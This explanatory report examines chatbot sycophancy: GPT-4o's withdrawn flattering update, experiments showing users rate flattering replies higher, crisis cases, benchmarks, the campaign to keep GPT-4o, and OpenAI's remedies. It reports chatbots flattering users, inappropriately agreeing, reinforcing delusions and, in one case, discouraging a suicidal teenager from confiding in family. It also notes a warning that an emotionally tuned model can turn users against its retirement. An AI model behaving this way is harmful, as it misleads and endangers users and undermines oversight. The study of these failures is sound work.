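Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their largest effect without any training. They sent 14 chatbots, including GPT-4o, 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. It rose in all 14 chatbots, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

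This is the best evidence for prediction 2, that conformity grows with the adviser's knowledge of what the evaluator thinks. Honest learning from the user's opinion is unlikely to explain it, because the grader counts only agreement that the facts don't justify. A chatbot can also infer what its user wants from the message itself. The 14 chatbots agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of the messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of those whose writers seemed open to it, though the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways.

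But knowledge of the user can't be the whole explanation. Personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even when it was with someone other than the user, while a long conversation about math, science and coding lowered it slightly. A chatbot may take on a sympathetic manner after a personal conversation with anyone, as people do.

The rise in all 14 chatbots suggests that memory has a broader effect than OpenAI reported in May 2025. But the users were invented and their profiles appeared right next to the message, while real memories are often sparser and less relevant. When the researchers put a long technical conversation between the profile and the message, the increase shrank from 7 points to 2.4, so a remembered profile may do the most harm at the start of a conversation.

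## Experiments on people who are flattered

The studies of training leave open whether people reward whoever flatters them. Prediction 4, that the evaluator's satisfaction hides the problem, and prediction 6, that evaluators resent frank replacements, both require that they do. Psychologists were testing this long before ChatGPT existed, and since 2025 researchers have tested it on chatbot users.

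### Flattery between people

The social psychologist Edward Jones set out the standard account of ingratiation in a 1964 book. Ingratiation means trying to get someone to like you, usually because you want something from them. Vonk explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that it depends on the motive. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation only if you have a motive such as hoping to borrow his car afterward.

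According to Jones, people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, and the target, who enjoys the compliment, has little reason to look closely. Jones called this the "autistic conspiracy." Both people feel good because they get what they want, and neither examines the exchange. A contented user's conversation with HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was much the same, since the flattery didn't require scheming and the user didn't suspect it.

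Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a blog post that summarizes research on careers, reports that Gordon found, across 69 studies, that flattery raised evaluations by 0.31 standard deviations, agreeing with the target's opinions by 0.23, and doing favors by 0.05.

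If ratings follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.31 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen flatterer gets a better rating than a randomly chosen non-flatterer about 59 percent of the time. An employer could tolerate that, but it is a bigger problem for a company that trains a chatbot on such ratings, because training magnifies small preferences.

Gordon also found that flattery works less well when the target notices it. According to the blog post, noticed flattery usually still helps, but the average effect of flattery in real workplaces was negative. Another meta-analysis, which Peck and Levashina (2017) cite in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, found that ingratiation correlated with better ratings, at 0.33 in the laboratory and 0.21 in the field. The two analyses disagree about whether flattery helps at work, but both found it less effective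 there than in experiments. This roughly fits prediction 3, since a supervisor has months of someone's work to judge by, while a participant in an experiment may have little to go on except the flattery.

### What onlookers think

Vonk writes that onlookers quickly notice ingratiation, especially when the flatterer depends on the person being flattered, who is less suspicious.

Peck and Levashina compared job interviewers with observers as part of a meta-analysis of 18 articles with a combined sample of 8,635. Candidates' efforts to make a good impression affected interviewers' ratings more than observers' ratings. Peck and Levashina had seen reasons to expect either result. An interviewer has to ask questions, listen and judge at the same time, so he may fail to separate a candidate's charm from his ability. But his close involvement might also help him see through the charm. The result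 fits the first explanation, which doesn't depend on vanity. A ChatGPT user trying to improve a business plan is similarly busy, while a person reading someone else's screenshot only has to judge the reply.

Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, studied how onlookers judge a leader who is flattered. Across 13 studies with 4,612 participants, people who saw a leader do favors for flatterers tended to find the leader naive and less competent. They also felt less committed to the leader and thought the organization less fair. Rogers and colleagues reason that onlookers see through the flattery, expect a sensible leader to do the same, and so conclude that a leader who rewards it has been fooled. But people who hardly knew the leader sometimes found the favor generous and the leader warmer.

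Chatbot users may face a similar social penalty, which an A/B test wouldn't record. People can enjoy ChatGPT's praise in private, but they risk looking foolish if they post it approvingly. Posts about flattering replies are therefore likely to be mocking, whatever the users felt at first. Rogers and colleagues studied leaders in organizations, so this is only a plausible extension of their finding.

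In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta attribute onlookers' dislike of the flatterer to envy instead. In their four experiments, described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), a salesperson praised another customer's dress sense. They argue that onlookers automatically compare themselves with the person complimented and so react badly to the flatterer, even if the compliment seems sincere. On reflection they may judge him more kindly, but the gut reaction remains. Envy probably explains little of what happened in April 2025, because HH praised almost everyone.

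Onlookers don't always object, either. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had 63 Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate for student representative. Some versions included a sentence saying that he had "always valued the students of this department." Students rated him higher when he praised their own department than when he praised no one. When he praised philosophy students instead, his ratings fell in between, and the differences from the other two groups could have been chance. A second experiment, with 175 students before exclusions, used a political candidate who addressed either university students or farmers. Flattery improved his ratings whether or not the participants belonged to the group he praised. But the flattery was one polite sentence in a speech of about 250 words, and the replies that made HH notorious were much less restrained.

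### Chatbots that take the user's side

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, asked whether flattery from a computer affects people as flattery from a person does. A computer gave each of 41 people one of three kinds of feedback during a shared task. Rogers and colleagues cite this experiment when they argue that the validation people get from flattery makes it hard to stay objective.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran much larger experiments, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first measured how often 11 chatbots, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took an explicit position for or against.

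On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the chatbots' rate was 48 percent higher. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a conflict. Voters had found the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The chatbots also endorsed 47 percent of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

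Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that AI affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did, which probably means 49 percentage points. The three results of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, and no ratio can be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was zero. If the figure is in percentage points, the chatbots endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in ordinary requests for advice. If it is a ratio, they endorsed about 58 percent.

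These rates also leave out most replies. A typical chatbot took an explicit position on about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The rates exclude replies that help with a bad plan without commenting on it, though a user could easily take that help as approval.

The main figure, 50 percent in the October 2025 preprint, hardly changed in the published version. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The *Science* version added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

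In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. The forum's voters had blamed that person, while GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the live-chat experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either sided with them or didn't.

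The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
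| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

These results strongly support prediction 4. People gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to put things right, so their ratings gave no sign of a problem. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." In the experiment that varied the stated author, sycophancy affected people more when they thought the adviser was objective. Participants trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

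The experiments had no neutral chatbot. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* explains that Cheng and colleagues told the comparison model to be critical of the user but polite, because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't separate how much people liked agreement from how much they disliked criticism. HH and the March version it replaced probably differed less than the two chatbots in these experiments, because the March version flattered users too.

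The live chat is closer to real use but harder to interpret. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case they had no need to apologize and the critical chatbot was giving bad advice. In the imagined conflicts, voters had found the person at fault, but the participants were only playing a part. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, including whether they would use the chatbot again.

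The evidence for Prediction 6 is weaker. In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher, or about 9 percent, so the critical one must have scored around 5 out of 7. People liked it less but didn't resent it. The users who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o had lost a chatbot that some of them had talked to for months, and one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't reproduce that loss.

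### Liked in testing, mocked in public

If people prefer flattering replies, that would explain why users preferred HH in OpenAI's A/B test, but not why the public mocked it.

Part of the answer is that users in the A/B test were reading replies to their own questions, while most of the people who laughed at the soggy cereal cafe were reading a reply to someone else. Even the man who asked about the cafe was in effect an onlooker. He wasn't planning to open one or hoping for praise, and he wanted to see what ChatGPT would say. But people do sometimes notice when they are being flattered themselves. At the start of 2025, Reddit users were complaining that they couldn't get critical feedback on their own work.

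Another possibility is that flattery pleases people at first but wears thin with repetition. Someone can take a single compliment as a judgment of his work, but after the twentieth he may realize that ChatGPT says this to everyone. Gordon's negative average for real workplaces seems to support this. However, the blogger points out in a comment that the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon allowed for how obvious the flattery was. Peck and Levashina's results also point the other way, since tactics such as flattery and agreement helped employees rated by their supervisors more than they helped job candidates meeting an interviewer, even though the supervisors had known their flatterers much longer.

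The timing doesn't fit well either. Users were mocking HH within days of its release, before they had much time to tire of it. They may already have been tired of the March version, but the users in the A/B test had used that version too. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't settle this, because their longest conversation lasted eight turns.

Perhaps the people who complained were a small part of the audience, as Mark Chen of OpenAI suggested. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if only one in a thousand hated HH, that would still be half a million critics, enough to fill social media for a weekend. An A/B test measures an average, which can favor a model that a large minority dislikes.

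The live-chat experiment suggests how large such a minority might be. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings of quality had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The sycophantic chatbot's lead was about a third of that, close to Gordon's figure for flattery between people. With a lead of that size, if one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the critical chatbot would give the higher rating about four times in ten, so many people evidently thought well of a chatbot that had criticized them.

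None of the traits Cheng and colleagues measured, including how much people used AI, significantly changed how strongly participants preferred the sycophantic replies. This is weak evidence against the idea that experienced users are immune to flattery, though they may still be quicker to notice it or more likely to post about it.

The remaining explanation is that people like mild flattery and object to blatant flattery. Gordon's finding about noticed flattery supports this, and Cavazza and Guidetti's polite candidate pleased people he wasn't praising. But blatant flattery can work too. In an experiment described by Scientific American, participants read an advertisement for a new department store that praised their impeccable sense of style. They overwhelmingly recognized the praise as a sales tactic. According to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Does insincere flattery work?*, people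 discount such compliments, but their favorable first impression persists and influences them more than their considered opinion does. People may therefore dismiss a chatbot's praise and still return to the chatbot.

The experiment in which Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies hints that warm flattery can backfire. Replies that took the participant's side raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral, but this gain appears to have almost disappeared when the tone was warm and human. The result only just reached statistical significance, and tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to apologize. This suggests that a warm manner can make people doubt an adviser's sincerity without making them less likely to believe the advice.

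HH's users in the A/B test and its critics were using the same model, so any difference in how blatant its flattery was must have come from their conversations. In most of them HH probably added a compliment that passed for friendliness. In a few it praised a ridiculous business idea or congratulated a man on giving up his medication, and people shared those replies. This difference in conversations and the fact that an average hides a minority are the best-supported explanations. Flattery also looks different to its target than to an onlooker, which helps explain why the shared replies looked so much worse to everyone else. Ordinary conversations vastly outnumber absurd or dangerous ones, so they decide the result of an A/B test, and HH could win even if its worst replies had already appeared there.

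## ChatGPT and its users after the rollback

ChatGPT kept flattering people after OpenAI withdrew HH. The March version of GPT-4o stayed the default until August 2025, and hundreds of millions of people a day used it. Their experience bears on two predictions that are hard to test in a laboratory. Prediction 5 is that a count of approvals misses rare, severe harms, but researchers can't put people in danger to test it. Prediction 6 is that evaluators resent frank replacements, but researchers can't let people befriend a chatbot for a year and then take it away.

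### People in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical instructions for suicide before he took his life in April.

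Nobody can work out a rate of harm from such cases, because reporters hear about the conversations that ended badly and have no comparison group of similar people who never used a chatbot. Some of these users might have broken down anyway. Heavy use can be a result of illness as well as a cause, since someone becoming manic may start talking to a chatbot for hours. The cases are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. A frank adviser wouldn't have sent the recruiter to the security agencies, however fragile he was.

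HH can explain few of these cases, because it was ChatGPT's default for only a few days. Raine's conversations about suicide and the emails to Altman from people who felt uniquely understood both began the month before HH's release. If OpenAI's training contributed, the fault probably lay in the longer series of GPT-4o updates.

Flattery may not be the whole explanation either. After Raine's parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, where the model's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth of 20 turns and then declined. In one conversation it calmed the user down for five turns and recommended professional help, then escalated rapidly after about the seventh. An adviser who starts out frank but gives in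 to persistence is still a kind of yes-man, so the two explanations overlap.

### What the usage figures missed

OpenAI didn't see how common disturbing conversations were. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

After GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder, using OpenAI's data, puts the number affected at about three million a week. That figure must include other groups, since these two total less than 1.8 million. The figures describe users after GPT-5 had become the default, and they don't measure how many people ChatGPT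 harmed, because many would have been ill without it.

An A/B test could easily miss a serious problem. Suppose a trial gives a new version of ChatGPT to a million people and the old version to another million, and about half of each group comes back on a given day. Chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 0.07 percentage points between the groups' return rates. Now suppose the new version drives 700 of its users into a crisis. Even if all 700 had been daily users and quit, the return rate would fall by only 0.07 points, which is no more than the usual noise.

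The people in the Times cases didn't quit, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some came back daily, for many hours a day, so a trial measuring return visits would have counted them as successes. Prediction 5 is therefore too mild. Axelrod and Page's leader at least sees an occasional disaster, but the harm could have looked like approval in OpenAI's usage figures.

In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more, but a company that judges its product by usage would count these heavy users among its best customers whatever the cause.

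OpenAI hasn't published the ratings that people in crisis gave ChatGPT's responses, so nobody outside the company knows whether they pressed thumbs-up. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and litigation may bring out some of this evidence.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI said it had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Kirgis and colleagues checked this independently in the fall of 2025. They had another AI model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user in 14 20-turn scenarios involving conspiracy theories, signs of mania and speculative ideas. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, because the version there may differ from the one developers use through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which the team also tested. Two assistants graded each reply and rated the strength of every instance of a behavior from 1 to 3. The table shows the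 average total per reply.

| Behavior | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (mainly overt praise) | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

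In ChatGPT, GPT-5 praised the user about half as much as GPT-4o did and escalated about a sixth as much, but it pushed back only slightly more. These figures are rough because each set of results comes from 14 conversations and the two graders agreed only weakly about what counted as sycophancy (a correlation of 0.21).

Model switching may explain the large gap between the two GPT-4o columns. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Some of the "GPT-4o" replies in ChatGPT may therefore have come from GPT-5. If so, the GPT-4o that people used in the spring and summer was probably closer to the API column, where the results are much worse.

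Even a single model's results can go out of date quickly. A test of GPT-5 through the API in August found about ten times as much bad behavior as good, but in October Kirgis and colleagues found more good than bad under the same model name. Nobody outside OpenAI can now test the March version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI never gave developers a dated copy of it and in February 2026 removed the API model that tracked the version in ChatGPT. The newest dated GPT-4o still available is from November 2024.

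### Why benchmarks disagree

Sycophancy tests can give very different impressions of the same model. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that the SycEval benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while the ELEPHANT benchmark ranks it as the least. SycEval measures whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. ELEPHANT measures whether it protects the self-image of users who ask for personal advice. GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, despite OpenAI's claims.

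Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that 44 studied models that openly accept a user's factual errors, while only 12 studied open praise of the user's abilities or character, GPT-4o's most notorious fault. Almost all of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about softer behavior, such as gentle criticism or a reassuring tone.

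Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used ELEPHANT to test a later model, ChatGPT-5.3. They gave it posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, and checked whether it validated the user, softened criticism or accepted a slanted account. They also presented some of the conflicts from each person's side to see whether it would clear both of blame. By these measures, 81.6 percent of its results in ChatGPT were sycophantic, compared with 63.6 percent through the API. The largest difference was in how often it accepted the user's framing. It validated the user's feelings about equally often in both.

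For GPT-4o, Kirgis and colleagues had found the reverse: more sycophancy through the API. But they mainly counted overt praise, and a chatbot can stop praising people openly while still taking their side in every quarrel. The 81.6 percent figure also overstates the problem because, as Klem and Peters acknowledge, gentle wording is sometimes just polite.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested models newer than ChatGPT-5.3. A simulated user sends five messages pressing for the answer he wants, and an automated judge decides whether the model gave in. Across eight current models, 94 percent of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, which suggests that single-question tests miss most of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4 percent of 390 scenarios, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about half. Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately chose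 difficult scenarios, so these aren't everyday rates.

OpenAI's models have evidently become less gushing since GPT-4o, and the latest model resists pressure better than the one before it. But the tests measure different things, so nobody can combine their results into a single trend from HH to GPT-6 Astra.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of users posted petitions and testimonials within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and that a student told Altman GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice,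 and did not bring it back despite protests.

This looks like prediction 6 coming true, with the ruler demanding his flatterer back. The protesters described it differently.

Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent said people depended on it for work. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow." Others gave their chatbots names and mourned them. Many were angry about how OpenAI had removed the model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

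Lai also found that about half of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 percent of the rest. These posts were no more likely than the others to express grief. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some people objected to the removal itself, whatever they thought of GPT-5's honesty.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 through March 2026. About 40 percent of the posts that could be interpreted included a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows those reasons, and a post could count toward two of them.

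| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared working history | 11% |

These posts came from only 6,270 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag aren't typical users. Wu also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only its sorting of reasons, on 200 posts. The broad pattern is probably sound because Lai, who had two people read every post, also found that relationships came up more often than work.

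Few people would say they missed being flattered, so these reasons can't settle the matter. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to sycophantic chatbots often called them objective and fair. A person whom GPT-4o had flattered for a year might sincerely remember it as kind and perceptive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)*, a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which comes closest to the idea of courtier capture.

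However, users can mourn a chatbot for reasons other than lost flattery. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play in 2023, users mourned as if their companions had died, although nobody had replaced them with franker ones. Some protesters also complained about the quality of GPT-5's work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, quotes one English comment that GPT-5 "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself."

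The measurements also suggest that frankness wasn't the main complaint. GPT-5 pushed back only slightly more than GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and in August, when people were calling it cold, its API version behaved worse than it did in October. Users had mostly lost praise, excitement and a familiar manner. Pulipaka and colleagues show that coldness can be a real fault, separate from honesty, so people can dislike a cold adviser without wanting a dishonest one. When the researchers instructed models to put accuracy first, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge users' feelings properly in 25.5 percent of scenarios, up from 0.9 percent. A different prompt, which also asked for warmth, cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy to 8.2 percent without making it colder.

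Prediction 6 is right that people will ask for a flatterer back, but only partly right about why. Most users who gave reasons wanted GPT-4o's company or manner, and flattery was part of that manner. Users also cared about work, choice and fair treatment, and would have cared about them even if GPT-4o had been blunt.

The campaign also exposed a weakness in comparing ChatGPT to a courtier and its users to a king. A king chooses his courtiers, but users learned that OpenAI could withdraw a model overnight. Only about 2 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about other models or ways to switch, and far more were demands that OpenAI explain itself or restore access.

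### Code Orange

By October 2025 there was evidence that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still couldn't spot harmful patterns over a long conversation.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

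On October 14, Altman announced that a new version of ChatGPT would let users choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. He said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and could now relax its restrictions. Users could soon select from personalities such as "candid," "quirky" and "friendly."

OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users after the rollback, and competition had made it stronger. Daily return visits were part of the evidence that had favored HH in April, and Turley now treated a safer model's weakness on a similar measure as an emergency. But most companies have growth targets, and a growth target isn't an instruction to flatter users. OpenAI also kept GPT-5 as the default and made the friendlier manner optional.

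It is harder to say whether the pressure changed the model. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 accommodated users more in the consumer product than through the API, as one would expect if OpenAI had made the product more agreeable to keep people coming back. But they couldn't tell which feature of ChatGPT caused the difference, and Claude and Gemini showed the same overall pattern.

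## OpenAI's fixes compared with remedies for flattery in organizations

OpenAI promised its fixes in posts on April 29 and May 2, 2025. Rulers, firms and governments had been trying to protect themselves from flattering advisers long before then. Most of their remedies rest on theory or experience, and few have strong experimental support.

### Remedies that people have tried

If an adviser conforms because his pay depends on his superior's opinion, the firm can tie his pay less closely to that opinion. Prendergast and Topel expect firms to do this, but the support for this remedy is mostly mathematical. Many firms keep pay fairly flat, as the theory implies, but they could have other reasons, such as employees' dislike of uncertain income.

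A firm can also replace the opinion with a rule or an outside measure. If a civil service recruits by written exam and hides the candidates' names from the markers, nobody gains by charming a marker. The exam will reject some people who would have done the job well, and Prendergast and Topel think firms accept such losses knowingly. The reliability of an outside measure also depends on who pays for it, since an auditor has some reason to please a company that hires it and can replace it.

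Machiavelli's few chosen truth-tellers still depend on the ruler's opinion, but they can be honest without fearing it. Erasmus wanted flatterers to be afraid, and Stice recounts in Genealogies of Modernity that he compared them with people who tamper with the prince's coinage and even considered the death penalty for flattery. But a ruler has to recognize flattery to punish it, and a courtier who knows the ruler is looking for it can stage a disagreement about something unimportant.

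In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed safeguards against groupthink, his name for what happens when members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to keep the group united. They may do this without any reward from the leader. Janis advised leaders to keep their own preference to themselves at first, ask every member for objections, have independent groups work on the same question and invite outside experts to challenge the plan. He also wanted one member to act as devil's advocate, and the group to meet again after a provisional decision to air its remaining doubts.

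Janis drew these lessons from American foreign policy, partly by comparing the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy and many of the same advisers handled much better. He already knew how each case had ended when he chose it, and later laboratory experiments on groupthink gave mixed results. Prendergast's model separately supports his advice that leaders keep quiet, because in the model a worker's report is most useful when he has heard nothing about the manager's opinion. The case for a devil's advocate is weaker, since experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than one who was playing devil's advocate.

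Organizations can also protect people who object. Since 1971 the U.S. State Department has had a Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can send senior officials their objections to a policy, and its rules forbid retaliation. But the department can reply to a dissenter and then continue with the policy. Protection from retaliation may not be enough, because according to Morrison and Milliken's theory of organizational silence, employees also keep quiet when they think speaking up is useless.

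Testers voiced their doubts about HH in April 2025 and OpenAI launched it anyway, so fear of speaking up wasn't the main problem. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI has to give honest objections weight in its launch decisions.

### OpenAI's promises

The table compares eight of OpenAI's promises with the nearest human remedy. Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI has carried out these promises comes from system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

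| Fix | Nearest human remedy | Expected effect in theory | What is known of its execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block launches over a model's behavior, including on testers' doubts | A protected counsellor | Strong, if a doubt can stop a model that users like | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but over test results |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | An outside measure | Catches flattery that users enjoy, if the grader recognizes it | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 in 2025, but gave no separate score in the safety tests for two later releases |
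| Give long-term satisfaction more weight | None, since the ruler still judges | Helps where users learn how the advice turned out | OpenAI's posts contain no definition or method |
| Let volunteers test some models early ("alpha" phase) | Janis's outside critics | Finds complaints that an average hides | OpenAI planned this for "some cases"; its later use is unclear |
| Train and prompt against sycophancy | Punishing flatterers | Offsets the pull of approval where the grader is good | OpenAI changed the prompt in April 2025 and trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score |
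| Let users choose a personality | None, since the ruler picks his courtier | Risky if the choice changes the advice as well as the tone | OpenAI expanded the set of personalities in November 2025 |
| Seek broader "democratic" feedback | Consulting an assembly | Helps if people judge general rules, not answers to themselves | OpenAI's post promises only to explore it |
| Announce small changes and known faults | Opening the record to outsiders | Doesn't change the reward, but onlookers spot flattery sooner | OpenAI published separate notices for small updates in 2026 |

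### Approval over a longer period

The table has no row for the first remedy that yes-man theory suggests, which is to make the reward depend less on approval. The rollback removed the model that OpenAI had trained with the thumbs signal, but OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop using the signal. On May 2 it still called the signal "often useful." Three days earlier, it had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." This may mean giving less weight to instant ratings, but long-term satisfaction is still the flattered person's own approval.

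Measuring it later does help in some cases. Imagine that people who get flattering advice on a business plan rate it 9 out of 10 on the day, and people who get frank advice rate it 6. Three months later, some of them know how their plans turned out. The flattered ones among these now rate the advice 2, and those who got frank advice rate it 8. Everyone else gives the same rating as before. If a share q of each group has learned the outcome, the average ratings are:

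flattering advice = 9 − 7q

frank advice = 6 + 2q

Frank advice scores higher only when q is more than one third. That value is plausible for business plans, since a bad one may visibly fail within months. But if ChatGPT wrongly tells a user that he was right in a family quarrel, he may never find out. For such questions q stays near zero, and flattery has almost as large an advantage in the later rating as it had in the instant one.

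The example also favors OpenAI by assuming that everyone answers the later survey, including people who quit after bad advice. Erasmus' warning about princes raised on flattery applies here too, because a person whom a chatbot has praised for months may judge its advice by the opinion of himself that it gave him.

Users' approval still had a role in GPT-5. The system used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer, when they switch models and how often answers are correct.

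GPT-5's router can send more questions to whichever model users like better, as a chamberlain decides which ministers the king sees, but it can't make a model's answers more flattering. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the fast model scored 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. The difference is small, so the router's choice probably had little effect on flattery.

### Training against flattery

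To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's responses in conversations typical of ChatGPT for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI concedes that system prompts have less effect than changes in post-training. Mikhail Parakhin had said something similar about the emergency prompt in April.

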